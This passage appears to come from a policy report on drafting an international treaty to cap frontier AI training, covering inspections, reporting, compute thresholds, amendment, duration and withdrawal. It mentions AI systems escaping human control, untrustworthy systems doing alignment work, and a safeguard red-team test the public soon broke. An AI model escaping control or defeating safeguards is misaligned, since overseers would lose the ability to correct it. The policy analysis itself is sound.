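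Nuclear safeguards show the risk of checking only what a state declares. Under the standard agreement with the IAEA, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes in its stock within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. Iraq accepted these inspections while secretly working on a bomb, partly at a site that inspectors visited, and the IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a model protocol that requires broader declarations and lets inspectors visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. An AI treaty that checked only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the original safeguards.

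The Chemical Weapons Convention combines declarations with two kinds of inspection. A party must declare its weapons and production facilities within 30 days of joining, and relevant activities in its chemical industry every year. Inspectors routinely visit declared sites. Any party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, declared or not, but none has done so since the convention entered into force in 1997. A request is a public accusation, and the government making it may have to reveal its intelligence, or may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

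Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues also provides for challenge inspections. The host country must open the site within 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it can have about five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Until the site opens, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, but the convention's record suggests that parties would have trouble agreeing to any.

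Twenty-four hours is enough time for a developer to delete a model's weights, which could take minutes, or to send a copy over the network without any vehicle leaving the site. Hiding thousands of chips and their power supply would be much harder. Challenge inspections are therefore better at finding an undeclared data centre than at establishing what it computed.

Inspectors need continuous access to learn what declared chips are doing. The draft would place inspectors at data centres, along with tamper-proof cameras and monitoring mechanisms on the chips. Nuclear oversight already uses similar methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. Intelligence agencies and armed forces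 would accept less monitoring of their own computers, and the draft allows different methods for sensitive facilities. That makes the treaty easier to sign but weakens inspection where a government could most easily hide a violation.

Under Article XIII, the technical body would evaluate AI models itself, so it would not depend only on developers' findings. Article XI covers suspicions that do not yet justify an inspection. If one party raises a concern, the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

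Whistleblowers could reveal violations that cameras and satellites would miss, such as a small team working on a prohibited training method. Article X would ban retaliation against them, cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. The ban on retaliation would help most in countries with independent courts. In a state that had decided to cheat, an employee would need to leave the country before reporting.

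### How often governments miss reporting duties

Governments often miss reporting deadlines even when nobody questions the rule. The Paris Agreement requires its parties to submit a new climate plan every five years. The latest plans were due on 10 February 2025, but only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline. About 120 had submitted one by the climate summit in Brazil nine months later. During a similar delay in a report on frontier AI, developers could release several new models.

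Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have a worse record of reporting. Since 1987 they have promised to file annual returns on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but for most of that time fewer than half did so. In recent years more than half of the nearly 190 parties have filed. The returns are a political commitment, and no inspectorate checks them. A high filing rate would not have exposed the Soviet Union's enormous secret weapons programme, because the Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while running it. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

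Reporting is much better under the Montreal Protocol, where almost all parties submit their yearly data on ozone-depleting chemicals. A committee takes up missing reports country by country, and a common fund pays for offices in developing countries that compile the data. The subject is also narrower, and a customs office can count imports of a chemical more easily than an AI regulator can evaluate a model.

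| Instrument | Who reports | What and when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers | Serious incidents, in 2 to 15 days | European Commission |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Parties | Chip registers, at least every 90 days; answers to concerns, within 5 days | Technical body, the United States and China |
| Nuclear safeguards | States | Changes in nuclear material, within 30 days after the month ends | IAEA inspectors |
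| Chemical Weapons Convention | States | Weapons, within 30 days of joining; industrial activities, every year | Inspectors from the convention's own organisation |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | States | Laboratories and outbreaks, every year | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement climate plans | States | A new plan every five years | Experts review progress but do not enforce targets |

The technical body of an AI treaty should track the share of known frontier models for which it has a current evaluation. The number of states that report would be a poor measure of compliance, because most parties would have no frontier developer and could say so in one line. If 150 of them forgot to report, the other parties would lose little information, but one missing report from the United States or China could conceal the most important model in the world.

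### How a compute threshold loses its force

Even perfect reporting will miss dangerous models if the threshold that triggers it is out of date. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms will keep improving models under any compute limit.

The size of the effect depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years will match one of *C* × *r*ᵗ today. With the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, the factor over five years is 3⁵, or 243, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

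A rate of threefold a year is close to the main estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the current rate higher, at perhaps fourfold a year.

| Assumption | Yearly fall | What 10²⁴ FLOP would match after five years |
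|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the interval | 1.8-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Rate cited by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Fast end of the interval | 5.3-fold | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The highest result is about 200 times the lowest, and the true uncertainty is even wider. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later used a different method and produced higher estimates, which it described as broadly consistent with earlier work. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that many past gains depended on large-scale training and were much smaller for small models. If that remains true, a ban on large runs would slow the erosion of the threshold. Restrictions on research would also slow it if governments could enforce them. None of these figures includes the gains from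 letting a model reason for longer, which require no extra training compute.

To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, the parties would instead have to lower it from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP over five years at the threefold rate. That is below the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which the draft lets people keep outside the monitoring system, could complete such a run in about three days. Yearly reductions would therefore work for a while and then become unenforceable, unless the parties also reduced the size of the clusters that people could keep unmonitored. This is a strong argument for adding a capability test to the trigger, as in the draft evaluation clause, even though such tests have their own weaknesses.

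### Changing the rules without a new treaty

Drafters can make an agreement easier to update by putting the provisions that will become outdated in technical annexes with a faster amendment procedure. Thresholds, test methods and lists of dangerous capabilities belong there. The duties to evaluate and report, the voting rules and the terms of withdrawal should last, so they can go in the main text.

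The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. If its Executive Council recommends a technical change to an annex and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If a party objects, the full conference decides. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a type of nerve agent missing from the convention's lists of chemicals. The parties added Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That was quick for a treaty, but a compute threshold that weakens threefold each year would have weakened about twelvefold in that time.

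Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol do not require new ratifications, but they still take at least a year, because the parties must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the formal notice. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, although a majority vote would be enough. The voting rule probably still helped, since governments that know they can be outvoted have a reason to negotiate. Expert panels must also review the science and technology at least every four years, which gives the parties a regular occasion to act.

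Shipping regulators solved a different problem, that of governments not getting round to approving changes. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted several sets of amendments in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but none entered into force. The 1974 convention treats silence as acceptance, so a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

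Article XIV of the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for a review conference every three years. That interval suits the main text but is too long for a threshold, which would weaken 27-fold between reviews at the threefold annual rate. The director-general's emergency power to change a threshold for thirty days helps with a sudden discovery, but after that either the United States or China could restore the old threshold by withholding its approval.

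A better default would be a threshold that falls by a fixed percentage every year unless the parties vote to hold it. A government that wanted a looser rule would then have to build a majority for it, whereas under the draft it only needs to block a change. The drafters would have to set a floor so that slower progress than expected did not bring ordinary university research under the treaty. The technical body would also need to publish its evidence before each reduction.

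Domestic law can still keep treaty updates from taking effect within a country. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not law that American courts could enforce. It ruled this way partly because it doubted whether Congress could give that power to an international body. The case did not concern adjustments to the phase-out schedule. Congress had already provided for those in the Clean Air Act, which directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American schedule when the parties speed up theirs. A statute implementing an AI treaty would need a similar instruction for changes to the annexes. Without one, American developers could lawfully keep working to the old threshold after the international one was lowered.

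## Deciding how long the agreement lasts

Drafters can give the treaty unlimited duration, set a fixed term with or without an extension, or include a relaxation condition, which is an event or achievement that loosens or ends a restriction. They can also choose different durations for different parts of the treaty. The duration of limits on training needs the most thought, because these limits burden developers the most and governments will want to drop them if the danger passes or a rival pulls ahead.

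### If the treaty does not say when it ends

A treaty with no terms on termination or withdrawal usually stays in force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end it if they all agree (Article 54), but one party may not withdraw on its own unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw (Article 56).

*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Barbara Koremenos's 2016 book on treaty design, describes indefinite duration as the default that treaty-makers modify when they set a term. It cites two legal scholars who consider the presumption in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties part of customary international law. If they are right, the presumption also applies to the United States, which is not a party to the Convention.

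North Korea faced this presumption in August 1997, when it announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea remained a party and later resumed reporting. A government bound by an AI treaty with no exit clause could argue that limits on a fast-moving technology are temporary by nature, but it could not know in advance whether the other parties would accept that argument.

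Changed circumstances rarely excuse a party either. Under Article 62, the change must be fundamental and unforeseen, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. A state invoking the article must notify the other parties and normally wait three months before acting, and if one of them objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. A state that learns of the change and carries on as before may lose the right to invoke it.

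Finke suggests that a party to an AI treaty might invoke Article 62 if a non-party gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. The argument would probably fail. Negotiators already discuss that risk, so it would be hard to call it unforeseen, and a party would have to do the same things to comply with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP whether or not a non-party was catching up.

The International Court of Justice has made it hard to end a treaty because circumstances have changed. Hungary tried to end a treaty on Danube dams, partly because of new environmental knowledge. The court rejected this in 1997, holding that such developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had provisions for dealing with them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty with adjustable thresholds, so drafters who want the limits to end in particular circumstances should write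 those circumstances into the text.

### Why states often choose a fixed term

Fixed terms are common. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* uses a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection, in which more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had a finite duration. An earlier Koremenos study, cited in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, found that about half of security treaties are also finite, with an average term of five years.

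Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a short term can make a promise more believable, because a government has less reason to break a deal that it can soon renegotiate. Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A limited term let both sides sign. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation continued through these short agreements for about 25 years.

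The United States and China would face a similar problem. Neither knows who will lead in AI in five years, so neither can tell whether a permanent cap would preserve its own advantage or its rival's. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states choose finite terms more often when uncertainty is high and they are risk-averse, and less often when such terms are burdensome. Renegotiation would be easier between two governments than among a hundred, which favours a shorter term for a bilateral agreement than for a global one. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting also shapes the choice.

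A short term is most useful if the parties learn something from it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model in which states discover how an agreement divides the gains and then renegotiate. In the model, "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, makes a limited term less valuable because it obscures how the agreement is working. This is a serious problem for AI agreements. If five years passed without a catastrophe, the parties could not easily tell whether the cap had prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway. They would learn more about the agreement's drawbacks, such as lost revenue and changes in each country's lead.

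If the coffee producers had failed to renew their agreement, prices would have fallen and they could have tried again, whereas governments that let a limit on AI training lapse might not be able to undo what developers built afterwards. Koremenos's evidence also explains only why a fixed term might persuade states to sign. It can't show that a fixed term would be long enough.

### How long a slowdown would need to last

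Proposals range from a couple of years to several decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that would gain a year or two. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, so Article XV of their draft agreement sets an unlimited duration.

Their main reason is that nobody knows how hard it will be to solve the alignment problem, that is, to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. They accept that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk, but say it might not be enough. Even if alignment proved easy, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. If leaders later found a shorter halt acceptable, they could agree to end an unlimited treaty, whereas under a fixed term, leaders who needed more time would have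 to win everyone's agreement again.

Supporters of a short pause reply that AI systems could soon do much of the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems might be unable to solve the hardest problems or too untrustworthy for the work. Systems capable enough to solve them might already be dangerous. This technical question is unsettled, and a drafter can't resolve it by choosing a number of years.

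Treaties can also take too long to enter into force to be useful for a slowdown of a year or two. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. Governments that wanted a brief slowdown would have to use a political commitment, a quick bilateral treaty or provisional application. Otherwise, the slowdown period might end before the limits took effect.

An agreement of unlimited duration may be hard to end when it is no longer needed. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse and proliferation. They would also want a cautious, globally monitored AI project. But these conditions appear only in their commentary on the treaty. Its articles require the two founding members of the Executive Council,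 the United States and China, to agree to any change. Either could therefore keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed, and would have a reason to if it expected to lose a renewed race.

Treaties of unlimited duration do end, as Scher and colleagues point out. Governments replaced the institutions of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with the World Trade Organization under a 1994 agreement, and the American withdrawal in 2019 effectively ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

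### Ending restrictions when a condition is met

Finke makes the most detailed attempt to find an alternative to both a fixed end date and an indefinite halt. He reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most dealt instead with a single state withdrawing before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

His proposal depends on several assumptions. The treaty caps training compute, much as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. NATO's members and China are parties, but some non-parties also have some capacity to develop frontier AI, though less than the parties do. No party can switch off another's data centres, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and they also expect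 large economic gains from it. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" is a reason to doubt that the American government would be that afraid at the outset.

Once a relaxation condition is satisfied, the parties would raise the cap in gradual steps. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition reflects a real fall in risk, even when companies have money at stake in satisfying it.
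- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its assessment changes.
- **Verifiability:** whether the parties can agree that events have satisfied the condition.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He suggests giving them weight in that order. The table lists his seven types of condition and his ratings.

| Type of condition | What ends or loosens the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
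|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Only the consent of all parties | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A date, followed by a vote on extension | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | A party's decision to withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | A period without serious harm | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | The creation of a joint international developer | Medium | Low | High | Low |
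| Progress in preparedness | Better safety research and stronger social defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deference to a later specification | Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke based these ratings on his own qualitative judgement and did not survey governments or experts. The ratings are not entirely consistent, since he rates precedent for a treaty with no relaxation condition as "low" in his text but "medium" in his table. He also rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, although he acknowledges that investigators may struggle to tell whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

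A deeper problem with the incident condition is that a quiet period under the cap is only weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe without it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. One database attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors. A global project would let governments balance development against safety research, but it could become more powerful than some of its members. If the cap could end only after a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the cap in force by staying out.

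Progress in preparedness comes closest to measuring what governments care about, but it is the hardest to define. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might reject an estimate that weighed the risks differently than they do. The parties could instead ask the council to judge progress on a list of technical problems, such as proving mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements or explaining all its outputs in terms people can understand.

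A test of resistance to misuse would be more practical, but Finke's own example shows how it could mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a safeguarded AI system, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had tied its cap to the first test, the cap would have risen too soon. A treaty that relaxes its cap based on such tests should therefore require outsiders to repeat them, with an open challenge before each increase.

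Finke recommends postponing the choice of a condition for relaxing the cap, because none is ready to use. The cap would apply from the start, and the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions within five years. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan borrows from the 1985 ozone convention, although that convention postponed the restrictions themselves, and Finke would postpone only the rules for lifting them.

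The five years are therefore a deadline for agreeing on conditions, and the cap could last much longer. If the parties agreed on conditions in year four, the cap would presumably stay until those conditions were met. The weakness is that a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of parties approve the conditions, which would remove most vetoes, but the United States and China would surely insist on belonging to that group.

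### What happened when earlier terms ran out

The dispute over how long the nuclear non-proliferation treaty should last was much like the one over AI. Neither the American draft of 1965 nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had an end date, according to Onderco. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind, and Switzerland thought a permanent commitment was hardly conceivable in such an unpredictable field. Italy's representative warned against putting future generations in "an iron corset", and Italy wanted renewable periods with an easy exit at the end of each. West Germany preferred a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on 25 years, roughly the age of nuclear technology at the time.

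However, the treaty would not have lapsed after those 25 years. Article X required the parties to hold a conference and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and it did not give them the option of ending it. The term was in effect a date for renegotiation, which made it much safer than an expiry date.

By the 1995 conference, the European allies had dropped their objections. Many non-aligned countries now wanted a limited extension to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. Some proposed a "red-light" rolling extension, under which each new period would begin unless the parties voted to stop. Others preferred a "green-light" version, in which each period would need a vote in favour. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. It also adopted commitments on disarmament, a stronger review process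 and a resolution on the Middle East. Many non-nuclear governments have since complained that the nuclear powers have not met their disarmament commitments, but those governments can no longer use the treaty's renewal to press for disarmament.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows that a fixed term can run out before the parties agree on a replacement. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads for ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. The extension depended on the American electoral calendar. The two governments completed it on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline and two weeks after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after fifteen years, with no successor ready.

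For frontier AI, the non-proliferation treaty's rule for what happens when renegotiation comes due is better than New START's, but its 25-year wait would be far too long. An AI treaty could require a conference in year five and keep the limits in force until the parties agreed on different ones. This would make a deadlock less dangerous, but a government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign or insist on an easier exit.

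### Whether an end date starts a race

Finke himself raises a strong objection to fixed terms. If developers are confident that the parties will not renew the agreement, they can spend its last years preparing to expand. Companies and governments could also concentrate their lobbying against renewal around the expiry date.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they would reach a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. If the cap ended overnight and the company ran all its chips for 90 days, it could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 300 times the old limit.

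The naval treaties between the world wars offer a precedent. In Washington in 1922, five powers agreed to limit their total battleship tonnage, to keep each new battleship to 35,000 tons, and to stop building them for ten years. The treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone, then or later, by giving two years' notice. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, ending the Washington treaty at the first opportunity, and Japanese designers were soon working on the *Yamato*, which would be almost twice the permitted size. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the pause ended.

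The treaty still held back battleship building for about fourteen years, and Finke counts it as a relative success. Its known expiry date affected when the race resumed but did not create the rivalry. Japan's leaders wanted to escape naval limits for reasons of strategy and national pride, and they might have broken or left a permanent treaty too.

An AI treaty of unlimited duration would not remove the danger either. Companies would still need large numbers of chips to run the models that the treaty allowed, and they could use those chips for training if the treaty collapsed. Inspectors and chip registers could reveal a build-up, but the build-up might be legal. Finke notes that the parties might have to extend the limits to cover such preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

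Two better remedies are to raise the cap in steps instead of removing it in a day, and to use a red-light extension so that developers could not count on the limits ending. If the cap rose tenfold a year, the company with 100,000 chips could train at 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year after expiry, and the parties could examine the resulting models before the next increase. Either remedy makes early investment riskier for a company, because it would not know when it could use the extra capacity for training. The objection remains strong against a treaty whose limits all end on one date unless everyone agrees to renew them.

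### Separate terms for limits and reporting

Drafters don't have to give every duty the same lifespan. They could let the training limits expire while the duties to evaluate models and report incidents continue. In plain words, such a clause could read:

> The duties to evaluate models and report incidents have no end date. The limits on training last for five years from entry into force, and the parties may extend them by two years at a time. If the limits end or the parties replace them, the duties to evaluate and report stay in force, as do the technical body's powers and funding.

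The case for a fixed term applies mainly to the limits. A cap may give one country an advantage, and governments cannot predict which. A duty to warn other states about an escaped model affects countries more evenly and is much less burdensome. The case for a fixed term is also weaker for testing, because the parties would need test results to decide whether to extend the limits. If the limits ended, testing would matter more, because developers would train more powerful models.

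The Iran nuclear deal set different durations for different provisions. Its caps on enrichment and on the uranium stockpile were to last 15 years, but inspectors were to monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore for 25. The London naval treaty also varied its durations, with limits on warships that ended in 1936 and rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships that had no time limit.

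The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had the opposite arrangement, with a ban of unlimited duration but inspections that ended after 13 years, in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a prohibited missile starting in the late 2000s. Inspections of declared sites might not have revealed the tests, but the parties had given up one source of evidence while the ban still depended on trust. New START's inspections also ended before its limits did. After suspending its participation in 2023, Russia said it would keep to the limits, but it no longer allowed American inspections.

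Without careful wording, two default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties could end reporting duties that drafters meant to keep. Under Article 44, a party that uses a right to withdraw must normally leave the whole treaty, so a government that withdrew to escape limits on training would also stop reporting unless the text let it withdraw from the limits alone. Under Article 59, a later treaty among all the parties on the same subject can end the earlier one if the parties intended it to or if the two treaties are incompatible. A new agreement on training limits should therefore state that the old reporting duties continue. Drafters could avoid both problems by putting the limits in a separate protocol.

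Setting separate terms for the limits and the testing creates political problems. When Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, he called its expiring limits, the "sunset provisions", unacceptable, even though some of the monitoring would have lasted longer. Supporters of a halt could reasonably object that testing does not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Governments might also find it easier to abandon the limits if they could point to the duties that remained. These are reasons to make the limits last long enough, but if they end, the other governments would be better off with test results.

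### What each design leaves in force in year six

Suppose a treaty enters into force on 1 January 2028. It caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires model evaluations and incident reports. In July 2033, the treaty's sixth year, a company in a member state wants to begin a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and another company's model breaks into a hospital network abroad. The table assumes that no party has withdrawn.

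| Design | Does the treaty still forbid the run? | Does it still require a report of the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| No clause on duration | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited duration | Yes, unless the parties have raised the cap | Yes |
| Two-year slowdown | No, the cap ended on 1 January 2030 | No |
| Five years, without extension | No, the cap ended on 1 January 2033 | No |
| Five years, with an agreed two-year extension | Yes, until 1 January 2035 | Yes, until the same date |
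| Relaxation condition for the cap only | Yes, unless events have satisfied the condition | Yes |
| Finke's plan | Yes, if the parties have extended the agreement or accepted conditions that remain unsatisfied; no, if they have let it end | Yes or no, on the same basis |
| Separate terms, without extension | No, though a cap that rose in steps would still forbid it | Yes |

Under separate terms, the company could start its run in July 2033 but would still have to submit the finished model for independent testing before using it internally. The other governments would learn of any alarming results within weeks and could start negotiating a new limit with a technical body and inspectors already in place. Under the five-year treaty without an extension, those governments would have to rely on whatever the company or its government chose to tell them.

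## Setting the terms of withdrawal

The most important member of an AI treaty can withdraw long before the treaty's limits expire. Each government will want withdrawal to be easy for itself and hard for its rivals, but the same clause has to apply to both.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) presents the usual case for a right to withdraw. States should join more readily if they know they can leave when others defect or circumstances change, and a long notice period should protect the remaining parties from a sudden exit. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because a non-party might develop frontier AI, and would otherwise omit it. Without the clause, the default rule in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would rule out most lawful exits, but a government with no lawful way out might break the treaty.

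### Who judges the reason for leaving

Most arms-control treaties use the same formula for withdrawal. Article X of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*). The withdrawing party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and say what the events are.

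The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge for itself whether events justify withdrawal. Other governments can argue that it is acting in bad faith or that the events are unrelated to the treaty, but the clause doesn't require their approval.

North Korea invoked this clause twice. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993, citing joint American and South Korean military exercises and an IAEA demand for special inspections, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's records, questioned whether these were extraordinary events. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

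On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day remained of the notice it had suspended in 1993. The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, and if the 1993 suspension was a revocation, North Korea owed a new three months' notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Many governments still do not accept the withdrawal, but the parties have never formally settled North Korea's status. An AI treaty should therefore state that a party that suspends or revokes its notice must start again with a full one.

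Both published drafts of an AI treaty copy the formula. Miotti's draft requires the departing state to describe the extraordinary events, but the draft by Scher and colleagues does not. Drafters should keep that requirement, because the other parties cannot offer to fix a problem they don't know about. The text could also give examples of extraordinary events, such as a non-party's training run above the cap. A state could still cite something else, but a weak excuse would be harder to defend.

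### Notice periods in existing treaties

Notice periods in the main arms-control and environmental treaties range from three months to a year. (Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, twice the period in the treaty.)

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give a reason? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | Notice also goes to the Security Council |
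| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | Notice also goes to the Security Council |
| New START | 3 months | Yes | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, INF Treaty | 6 months | Yes | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Yes | A state at war when the notice ends stays bound until the war is over |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No | No notice in the first year |
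| Paris Agreement | 1 year | No | No notice in the first three years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | No | No notice until a party has had four years of obligations |

A long notice period can outlast the government that gives notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but because of the agreement's three-year bar on giving notice and its one-year notice period, the country could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. It rejoined under President Biden 107 days later.

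The US exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was lawful and orderly. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the US right to leave. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued because Bush had not asked Congress for approval, but a federal court dismissed the case. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had not entered into force.

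Work on missile silos in Alaska began two days after the treaty ended, but the first interceptor was not in place until July 2004. Russia therefore had more than two and a half years to adapt after receiving notice. Developers of frontier AI could move much faster.

### Four months or twelve

Finke proposes four months' notice and Scher and colleagues propose twelve, because they are trying to protect different states. Finke wants to protect a party that needs to leave. In his scenario, a non-party that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The parties need to be free of the limit before the non-party can overtake them. The fastest frontier data centre completed so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. Finke chooses the shorter time, which he places at the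 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so most of those agreements required longer notice.

Finke assumes a cap so near the frontier that reaching it takes a whole large data centre. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same reasoning implies that four months would be too slow, because a thousand chips would reach that cap in about 29 days and a non-party could install that many in an existing building.

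Scher and colleagues are more concerned with the states that remain in the agreement. Suppose the departing state has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and can build more during the notice period. The company xAI said it built a 100,000-chip site in 122 days in 2024. A gigawatt site would hold roughly 700,000 such chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The table shows what the departing state could do.

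| Notice | New chips ready by the exit date | Secret training during the notice, on the old chips | Open training in the first 30 days after exit, on all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 4 months | 100,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 6 months | 100,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 12 months | 700,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

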